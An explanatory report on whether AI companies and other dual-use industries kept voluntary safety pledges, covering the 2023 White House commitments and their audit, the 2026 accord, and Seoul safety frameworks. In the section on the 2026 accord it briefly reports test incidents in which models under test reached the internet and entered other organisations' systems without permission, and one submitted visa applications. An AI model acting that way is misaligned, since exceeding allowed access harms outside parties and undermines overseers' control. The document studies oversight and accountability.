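# Were Voluntary Safety Commitments Kept? The Record in AI, Gene Synthesis and Other Dual-Use Industries

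## What voluntary commitments are and how anyone can tell whether they were kept

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to act in a way that the law does not require at the time. Such promises are common in industries whose technology is dual-use, meaning it has ordinary uses but can also cause serious harm. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have made them for decades. Artificial intelligence companies began making them in earnest in 2023, when the developers of frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) promised to test their systems for severe risks, protect them from theft and, in some cases, withhold a model if it proved too dangerous.

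At the federal level, the United States still relies heavily on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the latest set at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it a stopgap, since President Donald Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Much therefore depends on whether companies keep their word, and outsiders often have trouble finding out.

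### Three forms of promise

Companies make some promises to a government. Officials bring the companies together and publish a text naming the signatories, the companies that have agreed to it. In July 2023 seven AI companies gave the White House eight commitments on matters such as testing, cybersecurity and public reporting (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The companies may do some of the drafting. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that company leaders had drawn up a list of principles for the 2026 accord (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

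An industry code is a promise that competitors make together, usually through a trade group. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends. They have a code because a skilled buyer could use some sequences to rebuild a virus, as the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) explains in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). They are a fair comparison for AI companies because their product is dual-use, their leading firms adopted a code though no law required it, and an outsider can check whether companies keep it by placing an order.

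Five of these companies, which together had about 80 percent of world capacity, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. They announced their rules in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Each member promised to screen orders by checking the DNA sequence and the customer before shipping, and to keep the records for at least eight years. Members also reserved the right to refuse an order and report it to the authorities.

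A company can also write rules for itself alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in September 2023 with a set of protocols called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company as adopting them "unilaterally". The first version (Anthropic 2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous organisms. A model that crossed a threshold of dangerous capability needed the safeguards of the next level up. Anthropic also made a pause pledge, promising to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements in time. Such a policy is generally called a safety framework, and the company that writes it also interprets it and can amend it.

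These forms of commitment overlap. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework, so a pledge to governments was meant to produce company policies. Anthropic's first RSP included many measures the company had already promised the White House.

Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, sorted promises a little differently, by how far public authorities took part. They counted both an industry code and a company's own policy as unilateral, because the firms set the targets and the rules for compliance. They found that typical industry initiatives of this sort had qualitative targets and no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

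| Date | Scheme | Form | Core promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IGSC Harmonized Screening Protocol | Industry code | Screen every gene order and every customer |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Pledge to a government | Test, secure and report on new models |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | Company policy | Pause if safeguards lag behind capabilities |
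| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Pledge to governments | Publish a safety framework with thresholds |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Pledge to a government | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

The title of the 2026 accord comes from *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), but Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Lists of signatories also change. Eight companies joined the 2023 White House pledges that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had more signatories by February 2025. Companies that signed the same pledge may therefore have had very different amounts of time to carry it out.

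### Why governments ask and companies agree

Companies can make a pledge quickly, while a legislature may take years to pass a statute. The commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023 took effect immediately and were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House presented the pledges as interim steps while it worked on regulation.

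The other attraction of voluntary commitments is flexibility. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. The second advantage was relevant at Seoul, where the signatories included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, which no single legislature could have bound in the same way.

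Governments differ over what should follow voluntary commitments. The Biden White House called the 2023 pledges only a first step towards binding obligations. The signatories of the 2026 accord said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges but told Computer Weekly that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them (*AI Seoul Summit*).

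One reason companies accept voluntary constraints is fear of something worse. After a run of major accidents in the early 1980s, Canadian chemical firms expected new legislation and local restrictions on their plants, and they responded with their own code, Responsible Care. Börkey and Lévêque cite a 1998 inventory of 88 collective environmental commitments worldwide, 44 of them from the chemical industry. Most came from industries whose environmental record was under particular public scrutiny. The founders of the IGSC also acknowledged a commercial motive. Ralf Wagner of the gene synthesis company GENEART said that the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record".

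A company may also hope to shape future law or persuade its rivals to make similar commitments. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI counts the earlier White House pledges among the building blocks of a national safety regime. When Anthropic described its RSP, it said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt something similar.

A company can keep a promise in full without changing how it works. Börkey and Lévêque suspected that many industry codes mainly advertised measures that already paid for themselves. The 2026 accord raises the same suspicion, since Deutscher found that the signatories had already adopted several of its practices. Wang and colleagues therefore want signatories to report what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

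### Five verdicts

To judge whether a promise was kept, people need to know what was promised, and the wording often makes that unclear. The White House signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and fair-minded readers could disagree about whether a given company had done so. Commitments can also be narrow. The July 2023 pledges about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not apply to a company releasing a slightly weaker one.

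Once the promise is clear, five verdicts cover the cases. Suppose that an invented company, Northlight, promises to publish a safety report with every new model:

- Kept: Northlight releases four models and publishes a report with each.
- Partly kept: It publishes reports on three of the four, or publishes one of them months late.
- Openly revised: It announces, with reasons, that only its largest models will have reports from now on.
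- Dropped without notice: The reports stop, and the promise disappears from its website with no announcement.
- Impossible to verify: Northlight says that it wrote the missing reports but will show them to nobody outside the company.

The distinction between open and silent revisions is based on the pledges themselves. The Seoul signatories said that their approaches might evolve with the science, and that they would then publish the changes and their reasons (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Anthropic likewise committed in 2023 to a formal process for changing its safety levels. Calling a revision open means only that the company was candid about it, since an open revision can still remove the substance of a promise and the new version may not protect people as well as the old one did.

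Pause pledges need to be assessed separately because they are conditional. If a company promises to stop when its safeguards fall behind, its willingness to stop is untested until they do. Years without a pause might mean that the safeguards kept up, or that nobody looked hard enough for the danger.

Sometimes outsiders cannot read the standard. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described US rules for frontier models that the government had not made public. A company might follow such rules exactly and be unable to prove it.

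### Disclosure audits and practice tests

Some of the 2023 White House pledges called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as Fortune noted in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023). Academics and other outsiders partly filled this gap, relying mostly on the documents they could obtain.

The study by Wang and colleagues is a disclosure audit, which scores companies on what they have published. The researchers divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, for 480 scores in total. They used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents fell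 short or the search found none.

That zero does not prove a breach, because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to make such information public. A company might guard its model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) very well but not say how, because a description could help a thief. It might lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government. Or it may have published the document deep in a website, where the search missed it. The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to withhold details whose release would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

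A published policy also doesn't prove that a company follows it. A company can earn the point for a programme against insider threats by describing it persuasively, even if the programme barely runs. Wang and colleagues consider it fair that companies control their own scores through what they choose to publish. That is fair when the scores are used to measure transparency, but it is a serious weakness when they are used to judge behaviour.

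A practice test checks a company's behaviour directly. In 2006, before the IGSC existed, a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London apartment. Placing the order showed whether a seller would accept it more clearly than reading company websites could have.

Practice tests can also miss failures, depending on which part of the process they cover. Participants quoted in *Workshop Report Testing Sequence Screening* distinguished between testing a screening tool alone and testing it within a larger business process, such as an ordering system. A tool may correctly flag a dangerous sequence, but an employee can still approve the order. The result can also depend on who places the order. EBRC points out that research laboratories often share a single account among many users, so an order from a trusted account may pass where a stranger's would not.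 If the tester has a legitimate use for the sequence, shipping it may not breach the commitment.

Companies had to demonstrate their screening to join the IGSC, but as of 2022 the consortium did not require retesting, so passing at entry was weak evidence of how a company screened orders years later. The workshop report describes the consortium's two sets of test sequences for new members as significantly out of date, and neither was meant to be comprehensive.

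Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but their tests can't show who has access to its weights or whether managers seriously considered a pause. Checking those things requires someone inside the company. The 2026 signatories agreed to have external auditors assess whether their controls work. This could test what the companies do in practice, if the auditors examine the controls themselves and not only the paperwork. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public will learn the results only if somebody publishes them.

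### What can enforce a promise without a dedicated statute

Reputation is the first reason politicians give for expecting companies to keep voluntary commitments. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding" and predicted that the signatories would police each other because their companies were at stake. Reputation did push Canadian chemical firms to add monitoring and sanctions to Responsible Care, because the public would not otherwise have believed them. But those firms had had accidents and faced angry neighbours. The French chemical industry association faced no recent disaster or threat of legislation when it adopted its version in 1990, and Börkey and Lévêque judged that the weaker French programme would probably have little effect.

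A trade group can also expel a member. The Canadian association had that power but had never used it by 1998. Expulsion hurts a company only if membership is valuable, which depends largely on whether customers care about it.

Customers with large budgets can give companies a reason to keep their commitments. Under a White House framework for DNA screening, researchers with federal funding had to buy from providers that followed its rules. One provider, Molecular Assemblies, responded with a short public statement, *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, certifying its own compliance. Such a requirement gives providers a strong incentive, but a buyer who accepts a self-attestation is relying on the seller's word. Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging more, or refusing cover, when a company neglects its own safety policy, but they too would need a way to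 find out whether it had.

Investors can lose money if a broken promise leads to a scandal or a lawsuit, and a company that sells shares to the public must tell them about serious risks to its business. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Such a warning gives shareholders a reason to ask about safety, but it does not commit the company to safer conduct.

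General law also covers some promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for deceptive claims, and a firm that advertises a safeguard it has abandoned may be making such a claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the FTC was already active in rulemaking and enforcement when the companies made their first pledges. In September 2026, Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of frontier models, and Duball noticed that the FTC was missing. In some countries, a pledge can also matter in court without being a legal duty. A Canadian chemical company's failure to follow the industry code could count against it in a lawsuit over an environmental nuisance, but Börkey and Lévêque found that such codes had no influence on the courts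 in France.

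## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for the risks of AI, according to a White House account from later that year. In July the same four companies, joined by Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced eight voluntary commitments. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists all seven companies. In September 2026, under a different president, four of the seven signed a much shorter accord at the White House. By then researchers had audited the first set of commitments and published advice on how to write the next set.

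### The eight commitments

The 2023 text is three pages long. Two of its commitments deal with product safety, two with security and four with public trust. The right-hand column shows how many yes-or-no indicators Wang and colleagues later drew from each.

| Commitment | What each company promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking | 3 |
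| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and with governments | 4 |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and from its own staff | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws and report them | 2 |
| Provenance | Label AI-made sound and images, for instance with watermarks, so that people can recognise them | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish what its models can and cannot do, and what they are suitable for | 7 |
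| Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI | 3 |

The eight companies that joined in September 2023 were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. The White House announced Apple's signature in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

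The September group signed under a different scope clause. In July, a model was covered only if it exceeded the best models then released, and the White House text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of these. In September, a model was covered if it exceeded the signatory's own most advanced model. This suited companies such as Salesforce or Palantir better, because it covered a new flagship even if it trailed the industry leaders. Promises that mentioned no particular model, such as the one to support trust and safety teams, had no such limit in either version.

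The government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after he left office, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the commitments that companies had made to his administration.

### How the audit worked

The commitments included no test for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues devised one. They took 30 indicators word for word from the commitments and turned each into a question. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

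They then wrote criteria for awarding each point. To earn the point for trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team explicitly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made safety assessments part of the process before a model's launch and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

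The researchers collected blog posts, technical papers, model documentation and policies for each company. They also used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search service, for what the company had done under each indicator since the start of 2023, and they read the pages it returned. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company by its flagship model as of 31 December 2024, the cut-off date for all evidence.

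Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 (75.6 percent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people awarding points at random would have agreed about half the time, because the companies ended up with points on about half the indicators, so the agreement is less impressive than Wang and colleagues suggest by calling it substantial. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which companies would also have had trouble interpreting.

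The 30 indicators count equally, and OpenAI satisfied 25 of them, for a score of 83.3 percent. It missed the points for having an insider-threat programme, reporting its models' limitations, reporting their appropriate uses, empowering trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand the technology, a point no company earned.

Equal weighting of the indicators also means that public reporting, which has seven of them, makes up 23 percent of a company's score, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws make up 7 percent. These weights depend on how many separate things each commitment mentions, and the White House text contains no such ranking.

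### What the scores were

| Score | Points out of 30 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 25 | OpenAI |
| 80% | 24 | Anthropic |
| 77% | 23 | Google |
| 73% | 22 | Microsoft |
| 67% | 20 | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | 16 | IBM |
| 50% | 15 | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | 13 | Cohere |
| 37% | 11 | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | 4 | Apple |

The top four companies are one point apart, so one contested judgement could change their order. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for one judgement to reverse.

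The best figure for the average is 53 percent. Wang and colleagues give it as 54 percent in the abstract of their conference paper, 53 percent in the abstract of a longer version, and 53.3 percent in the results of both. The individual scores, as printed, average 52.5 percent, probably because of a misprint in Adobe's score. The researchers list the companies in descending order, but Adobe, at 36.7 percent, appears between Salesforce at 50 and Cohere at 43. If Adobe's true score was 50 percent, the average comes to exactly 53.3.

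Companies scored lowest on model-weight security, where a broken promise could cause severe harm. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but the higher figure is impossible because none of the other five companies satisfied more than two of the three indicators. If all five had satisfied two, the average would have been just under 21 percent.

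OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two indicators each. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and controls on who could enter them.

Companies also did poorly at sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, because they signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues did not count testimony to Congress or sales to government agencies, since neither involves sharing non-public information about risks.

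The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also did better, averaging 69 percent against 45 percent for the September group. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time to publish explains this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect that the July companies' ordinary business was already closer to the commitments.

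The effects of Forum membership and early signing are hard to separate, because the July group consists of the six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 percent, below the September average, which suggests that signing early did not by itself lead to better disclosure, though one company is weak evidence. The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports meant partly to make voluntary commitments easier to follow. It is just as likely that large frontier developers tend both to join such bodies and to publish more about safety.

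### How far to trust the scores

A company may have scored zero only because it published nothing on the subject, but the researchers respond that most companies could say more without revealing anything sensitive. At least one company had satisfied each weight security indicator with a public document, apparently without helping thieves, so the others could presumably have done the same. This argument is persuasive for general descriptions of safeguards, but it does not establish that the 11 companies with zeros had weak safeguards.

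A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken pledge when the pledge cannot be kept in secret. A bounty for reporting flaws attracts nobody unless people know about it, so failing to announce one is almost the same as not having one. Yet eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting, and the average was 34 percent. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme, but the researchers withheld the point because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. A security researcher deciding whether to probe a Salesforce model would have been unsure about this too.

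The scoring also has the opposite fault of giving some companies points for doing nothing. Eight of the 16 made no models that produce sound or images, and all eight got the full four points for provenance, in many cases because they had nothing to label. Every company got another point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and another for reporting what its models could do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. A company without sound or image models therefore started with six points, or 20 percent. Those six points would be more than half the total for a company that finished with 11.

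Wang and colleagues were also lenient when a company's conduct both supported and undermined a commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual abuse material. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step to treat all companies alike. Their doubts about the result led them to question whether such broad commitments mean anything.

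It is hard to tell from the audit whether the pledge changed anything. The audit covers only signatories, at a single date, so their scores can't be compared with those of non-signatories or with their own from before the pledge. The automated search went back to the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did, so a company could earn a point for something it had done before signing. The audit measures how closely companies' public conduct matched the pledge's text by the end of 2024, and a company that would have published the same documents anyway gets the same score as one that published them because of the pledge.

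An earlier check had the same limits. On the first anniversary of the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less progress on sharing information, on public reporting and on reports of flaws from outsiders. The two checks largely agree, but they are not fully independent because both rest on what the companies chose to disclose.

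The 2023 record is mixed under the five verdicts set out earlier. The promise of public reporting can be judged from published documents alone. OpenAI, the highest scorer, fell short on two of seven indicators for this promise, so it partly kept it. For most companies, the promise to protect model weights is impossible to verify.

### Advice for the next pledge

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations to governments. One was that commitments should be precise, naming both the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. A promise to carry out red-teaming, for instance, could specify how much will be done. They accept that the public needs a readable text, so they suggest putting such details in an appendix.

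The researchers also want governments to tailor commitments to each company. Some of the 2023 signatories mostly did not develop models, so a pledge to guard model weights made little sense for them. The White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse came closer to this, with different obligations for Meta and Microsoft because they run different platforms.

Finally, Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish their reports on each commitment six months after signing, so that the public can check whether the commitments were kept. They also point to a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each. They do not vouch for those actions, but they think every large AI company could keep such a page. When companies chose for themselves how to report, they tended to claim success in general terms. Meta, for example, said it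 had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, which the researchers had already counted under public reporting.

### The accord of September 2026

The next pledge came from the industry. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two people who knew about the talks told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

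The result is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the last two words being President Trump's preferred name for AI. It has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, by the count in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that a company training or deploying frontier models should have:

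1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
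4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies have long divided risk management in a similar way, so that the people who run a safeguard are not the only ones who judge it. Recent testing incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

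Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. All but xAI, now part of SpaceX, had also made the 2023 commitments. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, as Stan noted. Both had done better than Nvidia in the audit of the 2023 pledge. Eleven of the 16 companies that made the 2023 pledge did not sign the accord, so it covers fewer companies, though it still includes several of the leading developers.

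The signatories accepted no penalties and, at first, no timetable, but they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Critics objected to relying on goodwill. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre for internet policy, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

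### What has happened since the signing

At the signing, Trump promised to name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force brings in the commission, which Trump had left off the earlier list of agencies, but it does not make the accord law.

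The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). An incident at Anthropic had already prompted its first "action". A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

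On 3 December the six companies met members of the task force and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) listed from the White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board oversight is looser, since each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

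As of early December 2026, none of these dates has passed, so it is too soon to say whether the companies have kept the accord. Unlike the 2023 signatories, they have given outsiders something definite to check in January. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Which flaws of 2023 the accord repairs

Parts of the accord are easier to judge than the 2023 commitments. Two people scoring it as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 text would seldom disagree about whether a company has hired an external auditor or set up a board committee, but they would disagree about whether its internal controls are "robust". The December dates don't settle that question, because the companies write the minimum standards due in January themselves. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company met its own standards without showing that those standards are good.

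The accord also calls for monitoring to begin during training, a stage that the 2023 pledge largely neglected. Most of that pledge's promises about product safety concerned what a company did before releasing a model to the public. The earlier start is probably the accord's most useful change, because the incidents that preceded it involved models still being tested before release.

The 2026 pledge is narrower in other ways, since its four layers do not commit companies to publishing a model's limits, labeling AI-made images or rewarding outsiders who find flaws. In principle, the 2023 commitments on those subjects still apply to the five companies that made both pledges, but not to xAI, which never made them.

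The 2026 pledge suits its signatories better than the 2023 one did, because it is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models. However, all six signatories have the same obligations, including Nvidia, whose main business is chips. Wang and colleagues had recommended tailoring commitments either to each company or to its place in the supply chain.

External auditors are the biggest advance on paper, since nobody had the job of checking the 2023 commitments. How much they add will depend on who they are, because the companies choose and pay their auditors and may pick one with little experience of frontier models. Avani Desai asked who audits the auditors in a column about what its headline called a "giant loophole" in the deal (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and so stands to gain from stricter rules about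 who may do the work. The question is still fair, and proposals for answering it now have a literature of their own.

Public verification, the third recommendation, has made little progress. A company must announce only one of the items promised in December, the roadmap. It may keep its internal standards, its auditor's name and the auditor's findings private.

It will also be hard to tell what difference the accord made because, as Rugaber and colleagues noted, the companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. A short statement from each company of what it had in place on 29 September 2026 would have given later auditors a baseline, but the agreed milestones do not include one.

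The order of the deadlines will limit what the first reviews can find. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have standards for the auditor to apply. The target date for the first board review is also the deadline for the standards, so a committee that meets on time may have only days or weeks of compliance to examine.

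## The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, between the two White House pledges. The first sixteen signatories accepted a fixed deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, so anyone can check whether they met it. It is harder to tell whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised, and harder still to tell whether the companies follow them.

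### What the signatories promised

The deadline was the next AI summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. In the text that AGORA keeps on file, the core of the pledge is a set of four promises about what each company would do:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it.
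3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its weights.
4. Set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.

Companies were to explain how they had chosen the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it announced the pledge, the UK government said companies would take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. Companies also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, report on it publicly, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check that the companies follow their frameworks.

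In another paragraph, the signatories commit to a list of current best practices that closely follows the White House commitments of 2023. Seven of the sixteen, including Mistral, Samsung and xAI, had not made those commitments, so the Seoul pledge extended similar ones to new companies and countries.

The pledge has no auditor and no penalty. It leaves the most important judgement to the companies, which may keep developing a model if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below their own threshold. It covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a company whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess, though it had still promised to publish a framework.

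### Who published a framework

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the original sixteen signatories on whether they had fulfilled the pledge by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

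These grades reflect both whether a company had published anything and how good it was. At least four of the ten companies fell short of the pledge without getting an F. xAI, one of the ten, had published only a draft by the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI released the final version in August 2025.

Four more companies later joined the pledge: the chip maker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government was still adding names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

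By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. The count comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and first proposed such frameworks in 2023. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) also records which frameworks contain thresholds and which describe conditions for halting a model's release or development.

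| Company | Joined | Framework by December 2025 | Thresholds | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release and development |
| G42 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release and development |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release and development |
| Meta | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release and development |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release and development |
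| OpenAI | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release and development |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release only |
| xAI | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Release only |
| Magic | Later | Yes | Yes | Development only |
| Naver | May 2024 | Yes | No | Release only |
| Nvidia | Later | Yes | No | Development only |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Yes | No | Neither |
| IBM | May 2024 | No, only a summary of existing practices | – | – |
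| Samsung | May 2024 | No, only a framework for AI on devices | – | – |
| Inflection | May 2024 | No | – | – |
| Mistral | May 2024 | No | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | No | – | – |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | No | – | – |
| 01.AI | Later | No | – | – |
| MiniMax | Later | No | – | – |

Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework, which is a fair result, but only six published one that included thresholds, conditions for halting release, and conditions for halting development. The count of six is generous because METR records only whether a condition is present, not how firm it is.

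METR's entry for xAI is especially generous. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. Between the two versions, in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework quantifies the harm that xAI wants to prevent, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but an outsider can't tell from that how capable a model must be before xAI has to act.

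IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them apart from the six companies that published nothing, because IBM summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The pledge called for a framework focused on severe risks. IBM's summary is not one, and Samsung's document meets the requirement only partly at best. Both companies knew their own products when they signed, which weakens any defence that they make no frontier models.

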